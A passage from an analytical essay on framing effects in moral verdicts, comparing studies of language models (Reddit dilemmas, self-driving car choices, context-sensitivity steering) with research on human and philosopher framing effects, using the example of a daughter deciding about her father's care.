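| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

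The first column of figures is the baseline. On average, surface edits flipped slightly fewer verdicts than this, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat most of those flips as noise. This may understate how much the edits affected the models. A flip in their study is a single verdict that differs from the majority of three earlier ones, and chance alone produces this less often than it produces a split among three. For example, if a model gives one of two verdicts 90% of the time, its first three answers will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth answer will differ from their majority only about 12% of the time.

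With two possible verdicts, chance should produce between a third and two-thirds of the flips listed in the baseline column, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. So surface edits probably have a small effect. For GPT-4.1, the flips exceed even the full baseline.

Retelling a post from another point of view changes many verdicts, whichever baseline is used. Verdicts flipped for 27.3% of the third-person versions and 21.3% of the first-person ones, nearly as often as two different models disagreed about the same post (29% on average). If every post had one right verdict and the rewrites changed nothing relevant, the average flip rate of 24.3% would mean an average error rate of at least 12%.

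At least some of the rewrites probably changed something relevant. In one example, as printed in the paper, the narrator's "ex" becomes a "partner" and the break-up disappears, which could affect who should keep a gaming chair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changing the point of view can subtly alter how responsible or socially distant someone seems.

The models also used more confident language in response to the third-person versions, a change that a flip rate doesn't measure. The increase was equivalent to about one extra "clearly" or one fewer "perhaps" in 1,200 words, which few readers would notice in a single paragraph of explanation.

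Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often, and verdicts that blamed the other person flipped least often. Only this ordering seems safe to use, because the paper's exact rates for each verdict are too high to fit its overall flip rate of 12.4%. Across all the rewrites, including those that added cues, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. For GPT-4.1 only 28% did, so most of its flips were between verdicts that agreed on this, such as "the other person is at fault" and "no one is".

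Rewrites were also more likely to flip a model's verdict if its answers had already varied when it read the original post several times. The correlations were between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model, though the paper's abstract gives higher ones. So the daughter could ask a model the identical question several times, each time in a new conversation. If the answers varied, she would know that the model's verdict was more likely to change if she reframed the question. But steady answers shouldn't reassure her much, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated a 15% to 25% chance of a flip even when a model had almost always given the same answer.

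### Changing the instructions instead of the story

The last two columns of the table show the effect of two choices that developers usually make. One is whether the model must give its verdict before or after its explanation. The other is whether its instructions go in the user's message or in the system prompt, a separate set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Neither choice has anything to do with who was at fault in a quarrel, yet each change flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts on unaltered posts. In a larger sample that included rewritten posts, agreement between the structured formats was only 67.6%.

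GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of posts, but moving its instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. Repeating a question under the same conditions can therefore greatly overstate how stable a model's verdicts are.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these choices matter more than how someone tells the story. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the two tests used different mixes of posts. The test of instructions used equal numbers of posts from four categories of verdict. In the full collection, 55.6% of posts received the most stable verdict, that the other person was at fault. Fragile cases therefore make up a larger share of the test of instructions, which raises its flip rates. Each model also judged only 100 unaltered posts in this test, so its percentages could be off by as much as ten points.

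The biggest change, affecting 55% of verdicts, came from removing the instructions and giving the model only the post, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Some of this change is due to measurement, because another model had to translate free-form advice into one of the five verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all.

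The models did become much more lenient. When they had to start with a verdict, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. Without instructions, they did so in only 9.2% of cases and gave no verdict in 21%. Someone who chose a chatbot for its verdicts in a structured test could get quite different advice in an ordinary conversation.

Relabelling the options can change a model's moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran an earlier experiment in which a model decides who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. They first gave LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model, 50,000 scenarios with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". It appeared to have a range of preferences, including one for saving larger groups. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the preferences reversed, and the model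 nearly always chose (B) or failed to give a valid answer.

A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the options aren't balanced. Suppose (B) spares the elderly in 60% of the scenarios that set old people against young ones. A model that always picks (B) will seem to favour the elderly, even though age doesn't affect its choice. Oh and Demberg found such an imbalance in the earlier experiment's data. When they corrected it, some models no longer had significant preferences on several dimensions. Small changes to the prompt could still shift the preferences of every model they tested.

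The near-total reversal came from an old and weak model, so we shouldn't expect every chatbot to show anything so extreme. Oh and Demberg also found that models were highly accurate across different prompts when the scenario wasn't a dilemma. This fits the Reddit results, where rewording mattered most in cases that were already close.

### Models that reason before answering

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering should flip less if flips come from hasty answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four such models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B). The overall flip rate was 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. That overall rate is not far below the 22% to 28% they found when they changed the instructions for ordinary models.

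Three of the models make their reasoning visible, and the researchers found that the model checked or reconsidered its conclusion in 45.8% of 9,831 reasoning traces. Verdicts were less stable when models checked themselves. In dilemmas where models did so under every set of instructions, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% in dilemmas where they never did.

When one model checked itself on a dilemma, the others did so on the same dilemma 85.2% of the time. This suggests that hard cases cause both the checking and the flips, so the link between the two doesn't show that checking makes verdicts worse. But checking evidently didn't resolve those cases. QwQ-32B checked itself in 63% of its traces and was the least stable of the four models. Its traces often included "but wait" and went back over the alternatives without settling on a consistent answer.

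Larger models and more detailed prompts may reduce bias a little. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) examines eight cognitive biases in language models, including framing, on non-moral questions. Models with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) showed less bias in 39.5% of cases. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases by up to 14.9%, but made one, overattribution, worse.

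### People and models side by side

It is tempting to compare the 24.3% of verdicts that models changed with the 14% of judgments that people reversed, and conclude that models are less stable. Most of the available figures don't allow this:

| Who answered | What changed | Result | Like for like between people and models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (McDonald and colleagues) | Positive or negative wording | *d* = 0.50, or 0.22 after correction | No: a gap between averages, not a flip rate |
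| People (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | Only names, after 6–8 days | 14% reversed | No: a week's gap, life-and-death dilemmas |
| Four models (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Nothing | 4–13% gave mixed answers | No: three fresh answers, everyday disputes |
| The same four models | Surface details | 7.5% flipped | No: no people judged the rewrites |
| The same four models | Point of view | 24.3% flipped | No: no people judged the rewrites |
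| People and four models (Cheung and colleagues) | Which option "yes" stood for | Most models leaned toward "no"; people didn't | Yes: the same dilemmas for both |

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants had a week to forget their answers, but they could also remember some and try to be consistent. A model that answers in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers, so neither forgetting nor memory affects it. The Reddit study also offered five verdicts, so an answer could change in more ways than when only crossing the middle of a scale counts. Counting only changes in whether the narrator was to blame would lower the flip rate across all the rewrites from 12.4% to about 7%.

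McDonald and colleagues' results aren't a better match for the models' flip rates. A difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people whose answers would change with the framing, while the flip rates count every change in either direction, including those that would have happened by chance.

The models tested in the Reddit study and by Cheung and colleagues all came out by mid-2025. Developers have since replaced them, and newer models could have different weaknesses, particularly if the lean toward "no" depends on the details of fine-tuning.

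The only direct comparison left is on the yes–no bias, where people did clearly better. It covers one kind of rewording, which people happen to handle well, and they might lose their advantage on wordings such as "saved" and "die". But the daughter's two questions about her father differ in much the same way as the questions the models answered inconsistently.

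## Is every change of verdict between framings a mistake?

A change of verdict between framings needn't be a mistake if the two wordings convey different information, or if the case has no single right verdict. Psychologists and philosophers have defended people's framing effects on both grounds, and the same defences might apply to some of a model's changes of verdict.

### What a choice of words gives away

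A leaflet might say that 85% of patients survive at least five years after a treatment, or that 15% die within five years. If one statement is true, so is the other. But Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that framing effects show irrationality only if the two wordings are also *information equivalent*. Two wordings are information equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

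People can often infer something from the wording. *Framing Effects*, also by Sher and McKenzie, gives the example of research teams, which receive more money when the people allocating it read about the teams' success rates rather than their failure rates. Speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that generally impresses them, so the wording hints at their opinion. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation of why shoppers prefer beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". The first label suggests that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and the second that it is usually less fatty.

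When an experimenter assigns wordings at random, the wording no longer reflects the speaker's opinion. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, compare the resulting framing effects to a visual illusion in which two identical tabletops seem to have different shapes. People see the illusion because they rely on depth cues that work well for real tables. Similarly, a listener who relies on hints in the wording could go wrong in a laboratory but do well outside it.

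This defence works best when someone is describing a single thing, such as a team or a treatment. Sher and McKenzie left open whether it extends to choices between a certain and a risky option, such as the disease problem. The defence also requires that the hint support the change of verdict. When the daughter asks whether it would be wrong to move her father, she is probably considering it. When she asks whether it would be wrong *not* to, perhaps her brother has been urging her to do it. A predictor could reasonably learn something about her state of mind from her wording, but the wording is hardly evidence about where her father would be better off. A model that approves whatever she seems to be considering is following her current inclination.

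Many of the flips researchers have found in language models don't fit this defence. Changing "Case 1" to "(A)" gives no information about who should survive a car crash, and moving the model's instructions to the system prompt gives none about who was at fault in a quarrel.

### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On this reading, the two certain options in the disease problem differ, because more than 200 people might be saved under the first and more than 400 might die under the second. It would then make sense to choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

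In one of Mandel's experiments, the usual framing effect appeared among participants who took the number as a minimum, but not among those who took it as exact. This doesn't prove that how people read the number caused their choice, since people who are careful with numbers might both read them exactly and resist framing. Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research, describes a more direct test that uses the wording "exactly 200 people will be saved". Mandel predicted that this wording would remove the effect, but whether it does is disputed.

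Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, give two reasons to doubt that Mandel's reading explains their results. One is that the order of the problems mattered. Each participant saw two such problems, one about people being saved and one about people dying. If the wording had suggested "at least", it should have had the same effect whichever problem came first, but participants split more evenly between the certain option and the gamble on whichever problem they saw second.

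They also expected experts to realise that the numbers were exact, and so show a smaller effect. But on the first problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble in the "die" version and 32% in the "saved" version, compared with 83% and 43% of other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less susceptible.

The first reason isn't conclusive, because someone who notices that the second problem mirrors the first might start to read the numbers as exact. The second reason is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that the effects may be rational under some other interpretation.

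### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In Greek legend, Agamemnon can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez uses this case to argue that some framing effects are rational. When Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice as following Artemis's will, he prefers it to failing his ships and his people. When he thinks of it as murdering his daughter, he prefers to fail them. He knows both descriptions refer to the same act, but each draws attention to a real reason for or against it.

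McKenzie and colleagues give another example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, of a student torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. According to their summary, Bermúdez holds that choosing rationally in such a conflict requires being able to look at the problem from each side and think critically about how the two perspectives differ. Some framing effects may reflect this ability.

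They add that it takes a lot of work to show that a particular framing effect is of this kind, and that Bermúdez doesn't explain simple risky choices, like the one in the disease problem, this way. Agamemnon also differs from a chatbot that gives different verdicts in separate conversations, because he has both descriptions in mind. If the daughter asks one day about "breaking my promise to Dad" and another day about "keeping Dad safe", and the model gives a confident verdict each time, each answer leaves out half of the conflict. Bermúdez's argument supports mentioning the promise and the danger both times, even if the emphasis varies.

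McKenzie and colleagues also defend such changes more generally, on the grounds that people's preferences are often incomplete. A woman might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which she stops wanting it. If it costs $15, her values don't settle whether to buy it, and neither choice is a mistake. She isn't exactly indifferent, because then a one-cent discount would settle the matter. If the daughter's values don't rank the care home against staying at home, choosing differently on different days wouldn't show that either choice was wrong.

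If every case has one right verdict, a flip rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 10%. If half of those flips occur in cases where neither option is better and either recommendation is acceptable, the minimum falls to 5%.

But incomplete preferences excuse the daughter more than her guide. She has to do something, and an arbitrary choice may be the best she can manage. The guide's verdict that she would come to prefer the move implies that her values favour it, so the verdict is wrong if they favour neither option. The verdict that she would come to prefer keeping him at home would be just as wrong. If the guide's verdicts are claims about what her values favour, the minimum error rate in the example rises to 15%, with 5% from the cases that have a right answer and 10% from the cases that don't.

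### When the context might matter

Some experiments deliberately change things that could be morally relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for the sake of some benefit. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers used a language model to write up to three variations on each dilemma:

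- **Consequences:** a clause spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing "greater loss of life".
- **Emotion:** the story describes suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning "terrified screams".
- **Relationships:** the people who would benefit become the decision-maker's family or friends.

They tested 22 models, asking about each version 60 times and varying the question format and answer order so that preferences for a format or label would largely average out. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two of the models made little difference.

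The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. Changing the relationship shifted people's answers most, by 12.2 points on average, followed by emotion (10.5 points) and consequences (8.3 points). But for most models, spelling out the consequences had the largest effect.

It's uncertain whether consequences or relationships affected people's verdicts more, because the margins of error overlap heavily (roughly 4 to 13 points for consequences and 5 to 19 for relationships). The survey also told people to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this may help explain the weak effect of consequences, which people tend to weigh when they deliberate. So the survey isn't a good standard for what people would endorse on reflection. After some thought, they might give more weight to consequences, as most of the models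 did.

It isn't obvious which of these shifts are framing effects. Turning a stranger into a brother changes a fact, but describing screams that anyone would expect from people in pain may only make a known fact more vivid. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test clearly irrelevant changes, so some of the shifts could come from adding any detail at all.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Sauter and Schirmer found that a model could agree with people about the original dilemmas without responding like them when the dilemmas were changed. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched the survey's majority view (or lack of one) in only 35% of the original dilemmas. Yet it tended to move most in the dilemmas where people moved most, with a correlation of 0.61 for emotion and 0.52 for consequences. GPT-4.1 matched people in 50% of the original dilemmas, but its correlation for consequences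 was −0.12. With only 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, and most of the reported ones are below that, so the study doesn't show much about how closely the two kinds of agreement are related.

There is good reason to expect a gap, because a single verdict doesn't reveal which facts it depends on. Suppose two of the daughter's friends both advise her to keep her father at home, one because she thinks the daughter must keep her promise and the other because she thinks he is safe enough there. If he then has a bad fall, the second friend will probably change her advice and the first may not, even though they originally agreed.

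*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports a similar gap in judgments about whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced some patterns in people's overall judgments, but described the whistleblowers' motives as kinder and less hostile than people did.

A predictor could match everything the daughter currently thinks and still be wrong about how her view would change if she visited the care home or learned that her brother could move in. To check for this error, someone would have to compare the changes it predicts with how her view actually changes.

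### Turning sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer could also control how much context affected one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the original dilemmas and the variations, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the change had moved the model towards breaking the rule. They then added or subtracted multiples of this average difference while the model answered. Adding it increased the effect of the context, while subtracting it could remove or even reverse that effect. Subtracting it also lowered the model's scores on general tests of ability by one to three percentage points.

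The method may not work as well on other models. But if it does, a developer could decide how much weight family ties carry in a model's advice, and the daughter might never know. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity to context, while a personal assistant might need to reflect a particular set of values. The method gives no way to tell which setting is right. A low flip rate is also less reassuring if the setting can be adjusted, because a developer could achieve one by making the model less responsive to everything, including things that matter.

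### Missing a change of meaning

Some models already respond too little. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had almost perfectly matched people's. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so as to change the meaning substantially. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. These are some of the average ratings:

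| Behaviour | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigning to release convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard | to "shame" him to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase | looking for its "owner" to its "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps in the neighbourhood | to kill "stray cats" to "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

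Across all 30 descriptions, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18, and that of Centaur, a fine-tuned version of Llama, by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues think that models respond to similarity in wording rather than in meaning. This fits GPT-4o-mini well, but the other two models' ratings moved more than half as far as people's did. Some of the altered descriptions are also bizarre (in one, someone closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito"). All four models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

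*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also found signs of rigidity, with nearly identical patterns of moral reasoning across six quite different dilemmas. This evidence is weaker, because a model's explanations could share a style while its answers still depend on the differences between cases.

A model that misses small changes of wording will do very well on a test of equivalent framings. But it might also give the daughter the same advice whether she writes that her father has "now" agreed to move or has "never" agreed to. A fair test therefore needs some pairs of questions that should get the same answer and some that should get different answers.

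### Who decides which differences are relevant?

Anyone building such a test has to decide which differences matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this in their instructions for rewriting Reddit posts. One type of rewrite required the model to change a single "morally irrelevant detail", such as the weather, the décor or the time of day, without changing relationships, intentions or outcomes. This seems sensible for most quarrels. But the daughter's father may recognise his home by its furniture and wallpaper, and if he is most confused in the evening, the time of day could affect how frightening the move would be.

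A moral theory could supply the list. For a utilitarian, whether a hostage is a stranger or your brother matters only if it affects how well someone's life goes. On this view, people who break a rule more readily for their family are often making a mistake. On a theory on which we owe more to our families, they may be right, and a model that doesn't distinguish between strangers and relatives is missing a morally relevant difference.

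Choosing a theory lets researchers write the list in advance and apply it to every user, but they have to decide which theory to use. Smith's two philosophers, the utilitarian and the contractualist, would write different lists. If the daughter would still reject utilitarianism after careful thought, a utilitarian list would measure how well the model follows utilitarianism, which isn't what she wanted to know.

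Alternatively, we could call a difference relevant if she would let it affect her judgment after reflecting. McKenzie and colleagues similarly judge choices by the values a person is committed to. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use a similar standard when they treat a factor as biasing, but they *assume* that philosophers wouldn't endorse it on reflection. Such assumptions can be wrong. According to McKenzie and colleagues, people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and hearing the arguments for and against hardly changes their minds.

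If what is relevant depends on her own reflection, nobody can complete the list of relevant differences before she reflects. In reflective equilibrium, she can revise any of her principles, including the principle that some difference doesn't matter. Suppose she promised her father that he could stay in his house, and he has since forgotten the promise. At first she thinks that his forgetting changes nothing, because she still made the promise. A developer who relies on this first view trains the model to give the same verdict whether or not he remembers.

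She then asks herself why the promise mattered. If she decides that its purpose was to spare him from worrying about the future, and he no longer worries, she may conclude that his forgetting does weaken her reason to keep it. The model's consistency would then be a fault. She might instead conclude that breaking a promise is worse when the other person can't hold her to it, in which case his forgetting would strengthen her reason to keep it. A list that the developer fixed at the start would have ruled out both conclusions before she considered either.

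Still, some differences aren't open to serious dispute. It's hard to imagine the daughter deciding that her father's future should depend on whether the model's instructions appeared in the system prompt, which she can't see. A researcher could start with a provisional list of differences like this one and settle the disputed ones later, after showing each person both versions of a question and asking them to consider whether the difference should change the answer.

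The same model might have different error rates for different people. Suppose it recommends the care home only when told that the father has forgotten the promise. Changing its recommendation for that reason would be an error for a daughter who decides that his forgetting is irrelevant, but correct for a brother who decides that it releases them from the promise.

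## Does it clear the AI that people are framing-sensitive too?

The daughter's friends might also give her different advice depending on how she put the question. If this doesn't stop anyone from asking people about their values, it seems unfair to dismiss a language model for the same fault. Set out in steps, this parity argument runs:

1. People's moral judgments change between equivalent framings.
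2. We still treat people as sources of reflective values.
3. A fault that doesn't disqualify people can't disqualify a model, unless the two differ in some relevant way.
4. So framing sensitivity doesn't disqualify a model, unless someone can point to such a difference.

Philosophers have defended human intuitions in much the same way. Schwitzgebel (2015) replies to one such defence, by Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, that what matters is how large and common the effects are.

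People's answers can still be useful if framing affects them slightly, but that doesn't excuse an AI that is affected much more. On the yes–no bias, 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average depending on which way round the question was, while the bias in the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Where people and models are framing-sensitive at similar rates, the argument depends on whether they differ in some other way. People have special authority over their own values, can supposedly correct themselves, don't all make the same mistakes, and have biases that are at least familiar.

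### Whose preference is it?

Suppose a voter picks a candidate partly because his name comes first on the ballot. This is a poor way to choose, but it is still her vote and it counts. A pollster's forecast of her vote would just be a bad forecast if it depended on the order in which he listed the candidates.

The daughter has a similar authority over her reflective preferences. In reflective equilibrium, her own judgments have to fit together, so her endorsement helps to make a preference hers. On Railton's account, the answer depends on a fully informed version of her, but that version still starts from her psychology. A model's verdict is at best evidence of what she would endorse. If the verdict is that moving her father would be wrong, but she would disagree after careful thought, the verdict is mistaken about her.

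The daughter's authority doesn't make her infallible. What she thinks after a sleepless night may not be what she would want on reflection. In a discussion of Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a reader suggested that intuitions are useful because they reveal our commitments, rather than because they are evidence of moral truth. One of the two researchers replied that biases would still be a problem, because they would often keep us from finding out what our commitments are. So the daughter has good reason to look at her choice under more than one description, though nobody else can make it for her.

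Step 2 therefore covers two different practices. We treat people as sources on *their own* reflective values because they have this authority, and we would still do so if they turned out to be quite unreliable. That reason doesn't apply to a model, which has no authority over the daughter's values. We also treat people as sources on *someone else's* values when we ask them for advice, and then we can choose whom to ask. We should therefore compare the model with the daughter's sister, friend or doctor, not with the daughter herself.

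### The human adviser

The parity argument does better with this comparison. Neither the sister nor a model can make a preference the daughter's by endorsing it, but both can offer evidence, and evidence doesn't have to be perfectly steady to be useful. Vanessa Cheung, one of the researchers who found the models' lean toward "no", told 404 Media that if a friend gives you inconsistent advice, you probably won't want to take it "uncritically". That is a reason to be careful with the friend's advice, but hardly to stop asking for it. If the daughter can sensibly listen to a friend whose advice would flip in a fifth of cases, she can listen to a model that flips as often, other things being equal.

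She could look for a human adviser who is harder to sway, such as a professional ethicist, but it isn't clear that this would help much. Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a positive or a negative framing. In one, Carl stands on a pier and can divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman by making loud noises. Participants rated whether he should do this. The question described the result as either the swimmers being saved (positive) or the fisherman being killed (negative).

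This change of wording had a significant effect on the laypeople but not on the philosophers. Framing affected both groups in a version of the disease problem. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. One of the researchers accepts that readers might doubt the shark result, because it wouldn't be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell by reasoning alone where moral philosophers are as biased as everyone else and where they have an advantage. The daughter would likewise need evidence to tell how a model compares with her friend.

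Her sister has advantages that have nothing to do with framing. She knows their father, she can see that the daughter hasn't slept, and she will have to live with the consequences if her advice turns out badly. But a hospital social worker who meets the daughter for twenty minutes may have less information about her than a chatbot she has been writing to for a month. The parity argument is much more plausible for the social worker than for the sister.

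The model is the better adviser in one respect, because its framing effects are easier to find. The daughter can ask it about the care home in ten different ways in one evening, each time in a new conversation. Her sister would remember the first version, try to be consistent with it, and soon lose patience. So the daughter may never learn how much the way she first raised the subject affected her sister's advice.

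### Do people correct themselves?

A defender of human advisers might say that people overcome framing effects when they think carefully, and in 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on people who ought to be good at careful thinking. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two rescue problems modelled on the disease problem, one about lives saved and the other about deaths.

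The researchers asked a random half of the participants to reflect by thinking of arguments for and against their first reaction and considering how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds after they finished reading before they could answer.

On the first problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%, so the philosophers were at least as sensitive to the wording. The instruction to reflect didn't shrink the effect. Expertise on framing effects didn't seem to help either, but the evidence for this is weaker, because only 13% of the philosophers (about 65 people) claimed such expertise, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in such a small group.

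Participants also rated two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone saves five people by flipping a switch. In the other, someone saves them by pushing a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar or dropping a person there through a trapdoor. Among participants who had to reflect, 39% gave both versions the same moral rating, compared with 54% of the rest. So the instruction to reflect did change what people thought about the cases, but it didn't make them less sensitive to the order in which they read them. Overall, 45% rated pushing the hiker and flipping the switch alike if they read about the hiker first, and only 24% did if they read about the switch first.

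The experiment tested very brief reflection. The median time people spent on the first rescue problem rose from 45 seconds to 77, whereas the daughter might spend weeks visiting care homes and talking to her brother. Rescue and trolley problems are also puzzle cases, while her decision is about her own father.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that such experiments may miss what philosophers are good at. Philosophers might have the same quick reactions as everyone else but be better at deciding which ones to rely on. She points out that Rawls didn't count every moral reaction as a considered judgment. In a 1951 paper, he required the case to be fairly easy and of a kind that comes up in ordinary life, and the judgment to be confident and stable over time. A verdict that someone would reverse after reading the problems in another order fails the stability condition,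 so a careful philosopher wouldn't build a theory on it.

This only helps if people know which of their judgments are stable. Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion showed order effects as large as everyone else's. In a comment on his post, Rini replies that few professionals like to call their own opinions "unstable", so the question may not have picked out the right people. She would rather test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their work and believe it is stable. That would be a better experiment, but until someone runs it, there is little evidence that people can tell which of their judgments are stable.

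### When the principle moves too

People often correct a judgment by appealing to a principle, as the student who made two conflicting choices in the disease problem might. But if the order of the cases also affects which principles people accept, their corrections will have the same bias.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found signs of this. Their participants rated pairs of cases and later said whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel gives the figures for the professional philosophers:

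| Which case came first | Rated pushing and switching alike | Accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing someone | 73% | 46% |
| Flipping a switch | 54% | 62% |

Philosophers who saw the pushing case first tended to treat the two cases alike, and then to reject a principle that would distinguish them. It looks as if they adjusted their view of the principle to fit judgments that the order had already influenced. Expertise in ethics didn't seem to prevent this effect. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that among those with a PhD in ethics, 75% rated the cases alike in one order and 50% in the other.

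Horne and Livengood raise the possibility that participants learn something from the first case that rightly changes their view of the second. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unlikely for professionals who already know the trolley problem. Learning also can't easily explain the shift in participants' views of the principle, because everyone had read the same cases by the time they were asked about it.

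Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for the effect on the doctrine again in 2015 and didn't find it. 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read the pushing or trapdoor case first, and 59% if they had read the switch case first. The margin of error is small enough to rule out a 16-point effect like the earlier one, at least in the new experiment. But the new experiment differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, which is far too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

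The 2015 study did find a related effect. About 32% of philosophers who had read the trapdoor case said that harming one person to help several is morally *better* when done face to face, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing the hiker. A general principle shouldn't depend on which example someone has just read. Together, the two studies give some reason to worry that people's principles shift along with their judgments, but they don't show that this happens reliably.

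### Who remembers the correction?

Rini's objection to the early experiments suggests another way people may differ from models. She imagines asking Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a child drowning in front of you but give nothing to relieve global poverty. He has been writing about the question for over forty years, so he would remember his answer, and it would be very strange if he had to work it out.

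A model without stored memory has no record of its earlier answers when a new conversation begins. Suppose the daughter points out on Monday that the model's two "no"s seem to recommend opposite things, and it replaces them with a single, better answer. On Thursday, in a new conversation, it may give her the same two "no"s. If her sister had made the same mistake, the daughter could hold her to the correction, and the sister might apply the lesson to other questions without being asked.

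This difference matters less if the daughter saves the corrected answer and pastes it into her next conversation. Some chatbots also store notes about their users. Developers can retrain a model, which corrects it for every user at once, whereas a sister who learns from her mistakes doesn't help other families. But the daughter can save a correction only if she noticed the conflict. Someone who asks once and acts on the answer needs the model to have been corrected already.

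Remembering an earlier answer can also lead people to repeat a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the first rescue problem anchored people's answers to the second. Some people may have chosen the certain option because they read about lives saved, and then stuck with it when they read about deaths. Their answers would be consistent but would still depend on which problem came first.

So the claim that people correct themselves is partly about what they could do with enough time, a good comparison and a reliable memory. More thinking doesn't seem to be a quick fix for models either, since many of their verdicts stay unstable even when they reason at length. The human advantage is real but uncertain, and it may be close to zero for an adviser who gives the daughter one quick opinion.

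### One model is one adviser

Imagine that 101 judges each answer a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If independent voters are equally competent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's reliability rises as the group grows and approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

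Now suppose the daughter asks one model 101 times, and it either makes the same error every time or makes none. If a single answer has a 60% chance of being right, so does the majority answer, and asking 100 more times doesn't improve her odds.

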